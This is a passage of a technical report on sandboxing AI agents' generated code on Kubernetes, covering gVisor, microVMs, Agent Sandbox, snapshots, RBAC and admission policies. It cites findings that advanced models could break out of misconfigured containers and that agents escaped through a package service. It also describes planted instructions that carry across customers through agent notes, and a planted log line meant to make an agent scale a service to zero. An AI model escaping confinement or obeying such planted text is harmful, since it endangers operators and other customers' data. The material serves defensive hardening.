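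A microVM's overhead is minor for a large application but matters more for executors, which are small. The template in Google's tutorial reserves a quarter of a core and 512 MiB for each executor, so a microVM would double the processor reservation and add about 25% to the memory. For a thousand executors, the microVMs alone would need 250 cores and 127 GiB.

*Sandlock* (2026) argues that even containers are too heavy for a Python script that takes 50 milliseconds. It proposes confining the script as an ordinary process and aims to start it in under ten milliseconds. That is much faster, but it relies on restrictions in the shared kernel, so the boundary has the same basic weakness as a container's. Operators can also hide the start-up delay by keeping started pods in reserve. The choice of boundary accounts for only part of that delay. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to loading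 libraries and data, and reduces them by restoring memory snapshots in which these are already loaded.

gVisor doesn't slow plain computation, because the processor runs the script's instructions directly. It does slow system calls, so a script that opens thousands of small files is slowed more than one that adds up a column. Many of the published figures are out of date. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examined the overhead of opening files through the Gofer, and gVisor (2021) put the overhead of intercepting a call at about 800 nanoseconds, when a native call took about 70.

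gVisor's *Performance Guide* is out of date too. After Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, reported disk results that did not match it, the gVisor developer Zach Koopmans replied that the guide was about six years old and predated a much faster interception method.

Maiti found that, with current agents, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. His agents wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so users would hardly notice the slowdown. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found that a web server on an ARM board had lower throughput with Kata than with runc at almost every file size. These tests used different machines and workloads, so they don't show whether gVisor or Kata is faster.

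### Whether a shared kernel is too weak

Podala Narasimha argues that agents that execute generated code need more than a standard container, because one kernel vulnerability is enough for the code to escape. Nvidia engineer Zvonko Kaiser put it more bluntly in an April 2026 panel, saying "If it's shared, it's vulnerable," according to Superuser, an online publication about open-source infrastructure.

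Kernel flaws of this kind were common in 2026:

- In April, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that lets an ordinary user gain full control of a Linux machine. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces it to a 2017 version of the kernel and says that the researchers found it with the help of AI. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working exploit was already in circulation and that the flaw affected Kubernetes workloads.
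- In September, a security firm published an exploit for a memory-safety flaw that lets a process escape from a container. Whittaker (2026), in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*, reports that the kernel's developers had fixed it 47 days earlier, but Ubuntu had not yet shipped the fix. He found no confirmed attacks that used it.
- In October, six more Linux flaws became public. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, says that one had a working exploit and no merged fix.

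The delays matter as much as the flaws, because an attacker who waits for someone else to publish an exploit only needs to act before the operator can patch. The attacker could also be the agent itself. In *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that advanced models could often break out of badly configured containers when prompted to do so.

Copy Fail also shows how a second kernel helps. Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that it applies directly to ordinary containers, while in a microVM it affects the guest kernel. They list it among flaws that largely do not apply to gVisor. A script that exploited it in a microVM could take over its own virtual machine but would need another flaw to reach the node.

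Container runtimes also have their own flaws. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes three disclosed in November 2025. To exploit them, an attacker must be able to influence how a container starts, which a script inside a running executor normally can't do.

Sharing a kernel does not necessarily let an attacker escape a container. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the two years to May 2026, but many of them require hardware or features that a container cannot reach. Better container settings can help even before a patch arrives. Docker reported that an update to its engine protected hosts from Copy Fail when their kernels had no fix, although the exploit was public by then. An operator can also limit the damage by running untrusted executors on separate nodes that hold nothing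 valuable.

The argument still seems right for code that a model has just written, particularly when several customers share a node. The operator can't review the code, and the kernel flaws of 2026 repeatedly left periods when a public exploit worked and no patch was available. In most published tests, gVisor's overhead is small enough that avoiding it is a poor reason to accept that risk.

### Flaws in gVisor and hypervisors

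A separate kernel also adds software that can fail. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the published flaws in each engine over the two years to May 2026. runc had four, all of which allowed some form of escape. gVisor had three, none of which allowed escape. Firecracker had two that could be used to cross the boundary, both from 2026, and Cloud Hypervisor had two, one of which may have allowed escape.

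These counts are too small to rank the engines. A higher count may mean that more people are looking for flaws, and the authors don't credit a fifth engine, libkrun, for having none, because its developers don't run automated bug-hunting (fuzzing) on it. gVisor's count also depends on its own rules. Its *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* says that the project generally assigns public identifiers only to flaws that cross the sandbox boundary, so a flaw that gives an attacker control of the Sentry alone might not be counted.

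Vulnerability databases listed three flaws in Kata's isolation in 2026. In February, NVD's *CVE-2026-24834 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described a flaw that let a container's user take over the guest virtual machine, though Kata's developers believed that the host was safe. A two-stage boundary should survive this kind of partial failure. In July, GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, listed an escape from the virtual machine through a feature that Kata enables by default. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) described a critical flaw that let an administrator inside the guest become administrator of the host.

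A microVM also depends on part of the node's kernel. In October, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that a flaw in Linux had let a virtual machine read host memory in live sandboxes at Vercel, a cloud company. Researchers also used the flaw to run code on the host, but only in a laboratory. Reading memory alone may be serious, since a node's memory can hold other customers' data and credentials.

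Information can sometimes leak even when the boundary has no flaw. gVisor's developers do not claim that it stops attacks that infer secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor, and virtual machines have the same problem. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) found timing leaks between containers, gVisor sandboxes and virtual machines that used the same stored files.

Supporters of microVMs might reply with Prasakis's architectural argument that code in a microVM cannot call the host's kernel directly, so it has to get through the virtual machine monitor. He adds that security also depends on how well developers build the software. gVisor's developers similarly warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer or less safe, because the emulated devices around it can be more complex than a simple system call.

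A second kernel, such as the one gVisor or Kata provides, blocks many attacks that would succeed against an ordinary container, but only if someone keeps it up to date. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that engine developers usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but the products built on those engines could lag by more than a year. One product's default version of Firecracker had not changed for 399 days.

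### Agents that need less isolation

Janet Kuo, a Kubernetes maintainer at Google, told the same April panel that agents which only summarise text or do computation may be fine in standard containers. She would reserve stronger isolation for agents with side effects, such as those that run generated code or shell commands. Kaiser countered that even a summarising agent could be hijacked through its input or load compromised software, so operators should sandbox any workload they don't fully trust.

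Kuo's distinction is easier to apply to the parts of an agent than to the whole. SpreadsheetAnalyst's executor, which runs whatever the model returns, needs gVisor much more than its calling program does. As Kaiser points out, a library in the calling program could be malicious, but that is true of almost any web service.

gVisor's *Production guide* advises against sandboxing every application. The project's performance guide gives a trusted database as an example: the data is already inside the sandbox, so an attacker who takes over the database has no need to escape.

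### Harm that needs no escape

If an executor holds a customer's records and can send them to an outside address, a hostile script can steal them without attacking the kernel. gVisor's developers say that an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program keeps whatever access its configuration allows. For the same reason, running Replit's agent in a virtual machine would not have saved the production database.

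Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between a sandbox and its host from the boundary between the sandbox and other machines. OpenAI's agents escaped across the second boundary in July 2026, through the package service. Google Cloud similarly warns about databases, storage drivers and other services that sandboxed code can reach. These run outside the sandbox, and a flaw in a storage driver could compromise the whole node.

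A sandbox that better protects the host can have a weaker network default. Cloud nodes have a metadata service, which can give programs information about the cluster and access to other cloud services. On Google's Kubernetes service, pods under gVisor cannot reach the node's metadata, but pods in microVMs can until the operator adds a network policy that blocks it.

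## How Kubernetes creates, assigns and removes sandboxes

A RuntimeClass determines how a node confines a pod, but other software has to create the pod, assign it to an agent and remove it afterwards. Agent Sandbox does this. It is a project of SIG Apps, the Kubernetes community group that maintains the objects for running applications. The Kubernetes project calls it a "sandbox orchestrator" because it leaves confinement to the runtime.

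Red Hat, which distributes its own build of Agent Sandbox, warned in July 2026 that the build "does not by itself provide a hardened security boundary". To demonstrate this, it ran the same malicious generated code in an ordinary container, where the code could break out and reach the cluster's secrets, and under Kata, where it stayed inside the virtual machine. Agent Sandbox managed the executor both times, so the difference was due to the runtime.

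### The four objects

Agent Sandbox adds four types of object to a cluster:

- A Sandbox describes a single pod that keeps state. It has a stable name and can have storage that outlives the pod.
- A SandboxTemplate is a blueprint for Sandboxes. It sets the container image, the runtime, the storage and the network policy.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps a chosen number of Sandboxes from one template running before anyone needs them.
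- A SandboxClaim requests one Sandbox from a pool.

In Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart*, an administrator owns the template and users create only claims. This helps security because a claim names a pool and cannot choose a container image or a runtime. According to Kubernetes' *Runtime API*, the controller also rejects claims that set environment variables or add storage, unless the template allows it. If a program is allowed to create Sandboxes directly, it writes the pod's description itself, so the operator still needs the admission policy that requires gVisor.

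### One claim from request to deletion

Suppose the operator of SpreadsheetAnalyst keeps ten executors in a pool. A claim then goes through these steps:

1. The controller creates ten Sandboxes from the template and a pod for each. The pods start and wait.
2. A user asks for the value of their stock, and the calling program creates a SandboxClaim that names the pool.
3. The controller picks a ready Sandbox and transfers its ownership from the pool to the claim, a step known as adoption. Ownership is a link between Kubernetes objects: when someone deletes the owner, Kubernetes normally deletes what it owns.
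4. The controller writes the Sandbox's name and address into the claim's status, and the calling program sends its script there. Meanwhile, the controller creates another Sandbox to refill the pool.
5. If the user goes away, the calling program can suspend the Sandbox. The controller ends the pod but keeps the Sandbox object and its storage. To resume, it creates a new pod and reattaches the storage.
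6. When the calling program deletes the claim, the Sandbox, its pod and its storage go too. A claim can also carry an expiry time.

Adoption is fast because the pod is already running. A claim that adds environment variables or storage can't use a running pod, so the controller has to start a new one.

The pool also complicates security fixes. If an administrator adds gVisor to a template that named no runtime, the controller by default leaves the ten waiting Sandboxes as they are, so the next ten users could still get ordinary containers. The `Recreate` setting deletes outdated Sandboxes in the pool immediately. Neither it nor the default affects Sandboxes that users have already claimed, so an administrator making an urgent fix has to replace those separately. Network rules are easier to change because all Sandboxes from one template share a single policy.

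### Sandboxes, Deployments, StatefulSets and Jobs

Kubernetes already had several objects for running pods, and each handles failure, idleness and completion differently:

| | What it runs | If the pod fails | While idle | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Interchangeable pods | A new pod takes over | Keeps running | When someone deletes it |
| StatefulSet of one | One pod with a stable name and storage | A new pod gets the same name and storage | Keeps running unless someone scales it to zero | When someone deletes it |
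| Job | Pods that finish a task | Kubernetes retries up to a limit | Not designed to wait for more work | When the task finishes |
| Sandbox | One pod with a stable name and optional storage | The failed pod stays, unless the operator asks for a replacement | A program can suspend it | At a set time, or when someone deletes it |

A StatefulSet with one replica is the closest equivalent to a Sandbox, but the Kubernetes project notes that it lacks features such as hibernation. It is no less secure, because its pod can use gVisor in the same way, but managing thousands of StatefulSets by hand can easily lead to configuration drift.

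A Job would suit SpreadsheetAnalyst if every request needed only one script. It is less suitable for an agent that installs a package in one call and uses it in the next, because the executor has to wait between calls.

A waiting executor may run indefinitely. By default, Kubernetes restarts a Sandbox's container whenever it exits, so the Sandbox never counts as finished. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox Shutdown Time* warns that the timer for removing finished claims then never starts. The executor keeps running and retains its data until someone deletes it. Jobs avoid this problem because Kubernetes does not let them use that restart setting. For Sandboxes, the project recommends turning restarts off for single scripts and setting a fixed shutdown time for longer sessions.

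### From launch to version 1.0

Google announced Agent Sandbox in November 2025. Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.1.0!* introduced the first official release, which already had all four objects. Later releases changed the defaults and the format of these objects:

- Version 0.2.1 added a default network policy for templates that have none, according to Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.2.1!*. It blocks internal addresses and the node's metadata service.
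- By version 0.4.3, pools contained full Sandbox objects instead of bare pods, as Kuo (2026), in *Agent Sandbox updates*, reported. An admission policy that checks Sandbox objects can therefore cover executors that are still waiting in a pool.
- The release candidate for version 0.5.0 moved the objects from an alpha format to a beta one, `v1beta1`. Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.5.0rc1!* told users to install it in a clean environment, because it could not yet convert existing objects.

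The project has since reached version 1.0, but its objects still use the beta format. The project's installation instructions use 1.0.2 as an example, and Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* installs 1.0.6.

Some published instructions are out of date. Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox autoscaling* describes claims that refer to a template, but claims have had to name a pool since version 0.5.0. Anyone copying an older example needs to check it against the installed version.

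### How quickly a pool can supply sandboxes

Starting a new pod adds about a second, according to Kubernetes, and a user would notice that delay every time an idle agent resumed. Google made its managed version of Agent Sandbox generally available in May 2026. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that this version can allocate 300 sandboxes a second per cluster, with 90% of allocations finishing within 200 milliseconds.

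These are the provider's own figures. The announcement omits the pool size, runtime and test duration, all of which matter. At 300 claims a second, with each replacement taking about one second to start, roughly 300 replacements would be starting at any moment. If the pool ran empty, users would wait for new pods and possibly new nodes. Google keeps suspended virtual machines in reserve to refill the pool more cheaply.

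At 300 a second, a burst of 30,000 sandboxes would take 100 seconds to allocate, even if each one is allocated quickly. That delay may be acceptable for a training run, where the sandboxes then work for much longer.

### What survives between sessions

A used executor can contain a customer's files, installed packages, and text that an attacker planted. How much of this survives depends on what happens to the Sandbox:

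| Event | Memory | Files in the container | Persistent volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pod keeps running | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The controller replaces a failed pod | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Suspension without a snapshot, then resumption | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Suspension with a snapshot, then resumption | Restored | Restored | Kept |
| Someone deletes the Sandbox | Lost | Lost | Deleted |

A persistent volume is storage that Kubernetes manages separately from the pod. A snapshot is a saved copy of a running pod, including its memory.

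After a claim adopts a Sandbox from the pool, the Sandbox belongs to that claim and does not go back. But the calling program might keep one claim open and send several users' scripts to the same executor. If SpreadsheetAnalyst did this, one company's inventory could remain in a temporary file, and a script for the next company could read it. gVisor would not prevent this, because both scripts would run inside the same boundary.

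Instructions can pass between users in the same way. Suppose a supplier plants an instruction in the first company's inventory and the agent saves it in a file of notes. If the agent reads those notes while working for the second company, the instruction can affect what it does with the second company's data, even though that company never saw the inventory. A script could also leave behind an altered program or library for later scripts to run.

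Giving each user a separate Sandbox prevents both kinds of carry-over through the executor's files. If Google's figures are roughly right, taking a fresh executor from a pool adds only a fraction of a second, which weakens the usual argument that sharing is faster.

A separate Sandbox doesn't protect a user from their own earlier sessions, though. Notes that an attacker plants on a persistent volume will still be there the next day, which is a form of the memory poisoning that Podala Narasimha describes. An operator can start each task in a fresh Sandbox and copy in only the files the task needs, but the agent then loses any packages it installed. This loss is small for an agent that draws charts but larger for one that spends a week on the same software project.

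### Snapshots and stored data

On Google's service, a snapshot includes the pod's memory and the files in its container, but not its persistent volumes. Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* explains that, by default, a new pod resumes from the latest snapshot that matches its namespace and configuration. Two customers' executors can have the same configuration if they come from the same template, so without a further rule, one could resume with the other customer's data in memory.

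A further rule is to group snapshots by a label that identifies the Sandbox, so that each Sandbox resumes only from its own snapshots. The release described in Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.4.5!* made this label mandatory for the project's Python tools and stopped users from restoring an old snapshot through a new claim.

Operators can also share a snapshot on purpose. Kubernetes' *Snapshots* describes preparing one sandbox, saving it, and starting every later sandbox in the pool from that copy. This avoids loading the same libraries repeatedly. The operator must take the snapshot before any user's data enters the sandbox, or every later user will receive that data.

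Even a clean snapshot can be unsafe if it contains secrets or the starting value of a random number generator. Two sandboxes that resume from the same memory could produce the same random numbers, which is dangerous if they use them to make encryption keys. Google Cloud tells developers to reset such values after restoring a pod and to re-create its keys and certificates.

The commands in Google Cloud's guide give a service account read and write access to the whole storage bucket, although the guide says that permissions on a single folder limit a sandbox to its own snapshots. Several sandboxes may share this account, and code that obtained its credentials could read or delete other sandboxes' snapshots. Google also offers credentials limited to a particular path, which seem a better choice for a cluster with several customers.

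Restoring a snapshot does not undo changes to a persistent volume. An operator who restores a compromised executor from an earlier snapshot may reattach the current volume with the attacker's files still on it. To recover fully, the operator also has to check or replace the volume.

Expiry does not always erase data either. When a Sandbox expires under the default policy, `Retain`, the controller removes its pod but keeps its volumes. A claim's `Retain` policy keeps only the claim and deletes the Sandbox and its volumes. Snapshots are in a separate storage bucket, so an operator who promises to erase a customer's data needs a plan for deleting those too.

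Snapshots also limit the choice of isolation boundary. Google's service supports them with gVisor but not with microVMs, so an operator who prefers Kata can still suspend a Sandbox and keep the volumes, but loses the contents of the Sandbox's memory.

### Flaws in the orchestrator

The Agent Sandbox controller assigns executors to users and sets which storage each executor can use. A mistake in these assignments can expose one user's data to another, however well gVisor or Kata confines the code. The release candidate for version 0.5.0 fixed two flaws of this kind.

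The first involved labels and annotations, which are named values attached to an object. Controllers and network policies both find their pods by label. Agent Sandbox reserves some labels and annotations, but earlier versions let tenants (users who share a cluster) override them on their own pods. According to the Kubernetes project, this could lead to privilege escalation, hijacked traffic and spoofing. The fix protects the reserved values. In the current version, a claim can add labels only under prefixes that the administrator has allowed.

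The other flaw was that the controller could adopt, or take ownership of, pods, network services and storage that had no owner. It needs to do this when someone deletes a Sandbox object and creates it again, so that the old pod and storage belong to the new object. But an object without an owner might also be part of somebody else's work. The controller now adopts such an object only if the object has a label that explicitly allows it. Kubernetes called the missing check a critical vulnerability, though its announcement mentions no attacks that exploited it.

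The same release tightened authentication in the sandbox router, a proxy that passes traffic to sandboxes. None of these fixes changed gVisor or Kata.

Alibaba Cloud's separate controller, which uses similarly named objects, had a related problem. *ACK agent sandbox controller* lists a fix that restricts each claim to Sandboxes in its own namespace. Claims that cross namespaces undermine any separation between teams or customers that relies on namespaces. Two projects have now had to correct how they match users to sandboxes. That is only weak evidence about how common such flaws are, but it is a good reason to include the orchestrator in security reviews and updates.

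On Kubernetes versions 1.25 to 1.28, an administrator can turn off the feature that Agent Sandbox uses to validate its objects. If the feature is off during installation, the API server discards some of the project's checks. Permission to delete the definition of the Sandbox type also needs care, because deleting that definition deletes every Sandbox in the cluster.

### Agent Substrate

For each executor, Agent Sandbox uses at least one Kubernetes object, plus one pod while the executor is running. Royal and Hockin say that agent workloads are growing to tens or hundreds of millions of instances, most of them idle, and that starting and suspending them at this scale strains the Kubernetes control plane. Google introduced another open-source project, Agent Substrate, in May 2026 to handle such workloads.

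Substrate runs agents and other programs, which it calls actors, on a smaller number of long-running pods, called workers. When a request arrives for an idle actor, Substrate assigns it to a free worker and restores the actor's memory and files from a snapshot. When the actor is idle again, Substrate saves a new snapshot and frees the worker for another actor, as kagent's *Agent Substrate* describes.

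Substrate is faster because Kubernetes doesn't have to create or schedule a pod each time. According to kagent, a project for running agents on Kubernetes, Substrate stores its actors in a separate, fast database instead of creating a Kubernetes object for each session.

In a demonstration, Agent Substrate (2026) ran about 250 actors on eight pods, roughly 31 per pod. Whether real agents can match this depends on how much of the time they are idle. If each executor is busy 20% of the time, a pod can serve only about five, even with perfect timing. To serve 31, each can be busy only about 3% of the time. That is plausible for an assistant that waits hours for its user, but less so for a coding agent in the middle of a task. The demonstration also used a simple counter program, which has much less memory to save and restore than most executors.

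Substrate's documents say that several familiar controls still apply, including running actors under gVisor or in microVMs. CNCF's *Is a Pod the Right Deployment Unit for an AI Agent?* (2026) says that Kubernetes still provides networking, security and resource management. Substrate's own components also authenticate each other and encrypt their traffic with mutual TLS, according to *Agent Substrate’s Networking Layer is Built on Envoy*, a post on the website of the software company Solo.io.

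But Kubernetes applies its controls to pods, and here the pods are the workers, not the actors. An admission policy can check the description of a pool of workers, but it can't check each actor as it starts, because the request to start an actor never reaches the API server. Network policies also can't distinguish between actors on the same workers. In one of Agent Substrate's demonstrations, two programs share a pool of workers, so a Kubernetes network policy on those workers would apply to both, even if only one needed internet access. An operator could give each type of agent its own pool, but would lose some of the efficiency that Substrate is meant to provide.

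Substrate also reuses workers for different actors by design. Keeping users apart therefore depends on Substrate clearing each worker properly and restoring the right snapshot, as well as on gVisor or the microVM. The Solo.io post adds that Substrate's router forwards traffic without interpreting MCP, so it cannot decide which tool calls to allow. This limitation is real, although Solo.io works on the project and has a commercial interest in filling the gap.

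The project's developers say it is in early development and not ready for production. Taufen shared a first version of the project's security assumptions for comment in *Substrate Threat Model* (June 2026) and wrote, "We probably missed some important things."

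## Least privilege: what one runtime is permitted to do

Least privilege means giving a program only the operations, objects, credentials and resources that its task needs. SpreadsheetAnalyst's executor needs only a Python interpreter, the script, somewhere to write temporary files, and perhaps one processor core for a few seconds. It does not need to call the Kubernetes API or hold a password.

Isolation cannot replace it: a hostile script in a microVM can still delete a database if the operator has left the administrator's password there.

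The smallest sufficient set of permissions is hard to work out for an agent as a whole. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that an administrator normally fits permissions to a program's stated function, but a model "represents all possible programs at once". A pure code executor is easier because its job is always to run a script and return the output. The calling program and the tool servers have the real power.

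### Roles, and what they quietly include

After the API server authenticates a request, RBAC determines whether the sender may make it. An RBAC rule pairs verbs, such as `get`, `create` or `delete`, with types of object. A Role collects rules for one namespace, and a RoleBinding grants the Role to users or service accounts. A ClusterRole can cover the whole cluster.

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes RBAC permissions as purely additive, with no "deny" rules. An account can therefore do everything any of its roles allows, and an administrator who wants to remove a permission has to find every binding that grants it.

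Podala Narasimha limits each agent role to a single namespace and makes it read-only by default. The roles exclude permission to run commands in pods, read secrets, issue service account tokens or change RBAC, because an agent could use any of these to gain further powers directly.

Other permissions are broader than their names suggest. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* gives several examples:

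- `list` on secrets returns their contents as well as their names.
- `get` on `nodes/proxy` looks read-only, but it lets the holder run commands in every pod on a node, bypassing admission control and audit logging.
- `patch` on a namespace lets the holder change its labels, which may loosen the security rules for pods there.
- `create` on pods lets the holder start a pod under any service account in the namespace and mount any of the namespace's secrets.

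SpreadsheetAnalyst's calling program has the last of these permissions, so someone who took it over could use the permissions of any other program in the default namespace. This hardly matters in a cluster that runs only the tutorial, but it could matter a great deal in a shared cluster, and Kubernetes advises treating boundaries within a namespace as weak. A narrower role would let the program create sandbox claims but not pods.

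RBAC can restrict some requests to an object with a particular name, but not requests to create a new top-level object, because the API server may not know the name yet. A role that uses a wildcard to cover all object types also covers types added later, so installing Agent Sandbox would extend every such role to sandboxes without anyone editing it.

### Why an executor should have no token

By default, Kubernetes places a service account token in every pod. Any code in the container that reads the token can call the API server with the account's permissions. If the pod's description doesn't specify an account, Kubernetes uses the namespace's default one. The executor then also gets any extra rights an administrator has given that account for another program.

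A token for an account with no permissions is less dangerous but still carries some risk. Kubernetes lets any authenticated caller see which types of object the cluster offers. If someone later binds a role to the account, every executor that uses it immediately gains the new permissions. An executor that only runs code never calls the API server, so the operator can set `automountServiceAccountToken: false` to leave the token out without breaking anything.

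Podala Narasimha adds a monitor, Tetragon, that kills any process in a sandbox that tries to open the token's usual path. But Tetragon watches the node's kernel, and gVisor and Kata handle a script's system calls in their own kernels. The monitor may therefore miss the attempt in the sandboxes it is meant to guard, which is another reason to leave the token out of the sandbox.

### Scaling an application to zero

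An agent that obeyed the planted log line described earlier would try to scale the checkout service to zero copies. Kubernetes keeps the number of copies in the `replicas` field. A caller can change it by updating either the Deployment itself or its `scale` subresource, a small separate object that holds the count.

RBAC can allow or forbid an agent to change the number of copies a Deployment runs, and can restrict that permission to a Deployment with a certain name. It cannot limit the number itself, so a role that lets an agent scale a Deployment from three copies to six also lets it scale the Deployment to zero.

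An admission policy can check the values in a request that RBAC has already allowed. The API server evaluates the request against the policy's expressions, which are written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), and every expression must be true. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains that a policy takes effect only when a second object, called a binding, activates it. The binding also determines whether a failed check blocks the request, returns a warning or only adds a note to the audit record.

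Podala Narasimha's policy works like this:

1. It covers requests to create, update or delete Deployments and StatefulSets, including their `scale` subresources.
2. It applies only if the caller is a service account in the `agents` namespace.
3. It rejects changes in the `agents` namespace itself and in namespaces whose names begin with `kube-`, where the cluster's own components run.
4. It rejects every deletion and tells the agent to propose the change for review instead.
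5. If the request includes a replica count, the count must be greater than zero.
6. If the API server cannot evaluate the policy, it rejects the request.

An agent that tries to scale the checkout Deployment to zero copies fails the fifth check, which requires more than zero copies, and gets the message "agents may not scale workloads to zero". The check works even if the agent bypasses the agent gateway and calls the API server directly.

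Policy authors can easily forget the `scale` subresource. In Red Hat's *CAPI / MAPI MachineSet VAPs don't cover the scale subresource*, an engineer reports that two policies for groups of machines covered only the main object, so an ordinary scaling command bypassed both. A controller would reverse the change, but the cluster might create or delete machines in the meantime. *Restrict Scale*, a sample policy for Kyverno, a separate policy engine, covers both the main object and the subresource.

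Podala Narasimha's policy names both routes too, but it has a possible gap in the fifth check, which lets through any request without a count. This is harmless for a Deployment, because Kubernetes fills in a default of one copy. In a `scale` object the count is optional, and software often drops optional numbers that equal zero when it converts an object between forms. If the API server does this before it evaluates the policy, the count will be missing and the policy will admit the request it was written to stop. Podala Narasimha reports no tests of the policy, so an operator should try scaling to zero by both routes before relying on it.

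The second condition has a clearer problem because, in his own architecture, a tool server in another namespace makes the changes. The server's account is not in `agents`, so the printed policy ignores its requests. In describing the architecture, he does call for policies that also match tool servers, but an operator who copied only the listing would leave the tool server's changes unchecked.

Reducing a busy service from twenty copies to one could take it down just as effectively as reducing it to zero. Kubernetes policies can read the old version of an object, so a rule can compare the old and new counts. A rule can also take its limit from a separate object, as in an example that allows three copies in test environments and 100 elsewhere. But somebody has to choose the limits, and a limit that suits a quiet night may block a necessary repair the next day.

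### What a sandbox's pod may contain

Admission control also checks the pods that run agents and their code. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels. Privileged has no restrictions. Baseline blocks known ways to gain extra privileges, such as sharing the node's network or mounting its folders. Restricted also requires containers to run without administrator rights, use a system call filter and drop nearly all Linux capabilities.

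Podala Narasimha applies Restricted to every namespace that holds agents or sandboxes. Restricted has no rule on an executor's runtime, service account token or resource limits. Kubernetes recommends no single level for sandboxed pods, because the protections they need depend on the kind of sandbox.

Podala Narasimha's sandbox manifest, the file that describes the executor, fills most of those gaps:

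- `runtimeClassName: gvisor` runs the pod under gVisor.
- `automountServiceAccountToken: false` leaves out the Kubernetes credential.
- `runAsNonRoot: true` stops the container from running as the administrator.
- `seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}` applies the container runtime's standard system call filter.
- The image name ends in a digest, a fingerprint of the image's contents, so nobody can substitute another image under the same name.
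- `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` prevents a program from gaining more privileges than the process that started it.
- `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` stops a script from altering the programs and libraries in the image.
- `capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}` removes every Linux capability.
- The limits allow one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space.
- A scratch folder of up to 512 MiB gives the script somewhere to write, and Kubernetes deletes it with the pod.

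A manifest protects only the sandbox that it describes. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* applies similar rules to every Sandbox object in the cluster and rejects those that break them. It requires gVisor, no automatic token, a non-administrator user, no capabilities, and limits on processor time and memory. It also forbids settings that the manifest simply doesn't use:

- sharing the node's network, process list or channels for communication between processes;
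- taking over a network port on the node;
- mounting a folder from the node;
- running a privileged container, which would bypass most other restrictions;
- changing kernel settings, or uncovering kernel information that the runtime normally hides;
- mounting a token or certificate through a "projected" volume, which would get round the rule on automatic tokens.

Two further rules apply to Google's service. They require settings that direct the pod to nodes with gVisor and permit it to run there.

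The manifest, the policy and the standard differ in ways that matter to anyone who combines them:

| | Podala Narasimha's manifest | Agent Sandbox's policy | Restricted standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | gVisor | gVisor required | No rule |
| Automatic service account token | Off | Must be off | No rule |
| Privilege escalation | Off | Blocks only privileged containers | Must be off |
| System call filter | Runtime's default | No rule | Required |
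| Read-only root filesystem | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| Processor and memory limits | One core, 1 GiB | Required, at any value | No rule |
| Google's node settings | Absent | Required | No rule |

Agent Sandbox's example of a compliant manifest would fail the Restricted standard because it neither sets a system call filter nor bans privilege escalation. Podala Narasimha's manifest lacks Google's node settings, so it would fail Agent Sandbox's policy. An operator who enforces both the standard and the policy needs a manifest that combines the settings each requires.

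Agent Sandbox's policy checks every container in the pod, including those that run before the main one starts. Otherwise, someone could pair a harmless main container with a privileged one that runs first. When a sandbox claim produces a Sandbox that breaks the policy, the error appears in the controller's log, so a developer who looks only at the claim may not see why no executor started.

The policy covers Sandbox objects but not ordinary pods, so SpreadsheetAnalyst's calling program could avoid it by creating a pod directly. The Restricted standard would still apply to that pod if the namespace enforced it, but that standard doesn't require gVisor, so the operator also needs to remove the program's RBAC permission to create pods. The policy's published rules also don't stop an operator from mounting a database password in a sandbox as an ordinary secret, which the Restricted standard explicitly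 allows.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, restricting privileges matters less when a workload is separated from the node's kernel, so some of these settings may seem unnecessary inside gVisor. For a script that draws a chart, the extra settings cause almost no inconvenience, so an operator may as well keep them. An agent that installs system packages usually needs administrator rights and a writable file system. If that agent already runs under gVisor, allowing both seems much less risky than giving it a token.

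Resource limits protect the node's other users from a runaway script. A limit caps what a container can use, while a reservation only sets how much room the scheduler leaves for it. Linux slows a container that reaches its processor limit and kills a process if the container exceeds its memory limit. Agent Sandbox's policy requires limits but sets no maximum, so a sandbox with a limit of 64 cores would pass. A limit on each executor also doesn't stop a faulty calling program from creating a thousand executors. Kubernetes suggests preventing this with resource quotas, which can cap the number of objects in a namespace.

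### Credential proxies

Many agents have to call services that require a secret, such as GitHub. A credential proxy lets code use the secret without holding it. In Maiti's design, the proxy is a second container in the agent's pod, called a sidecar:

1. The agent sends a request, without a key, to the sidecar at a local address.
2. The sidecar checks that the destination is on a list, and limits the size and frequency of requests.
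3. If the request passes, the sidecar adds the key and forwards it to the real service.
4. The sidecar returns the response to the agent.

Maiti writes that this "eliminates the entire class of credential exposure vulnerabilities" he found when he audited his company's agents. He acknowledges that an attacker who compromises an agent gains access to the proxy. His results don't test the claim, because they come from virtual machines and the sidecar is part of the Kubernetes design the company was moving to.

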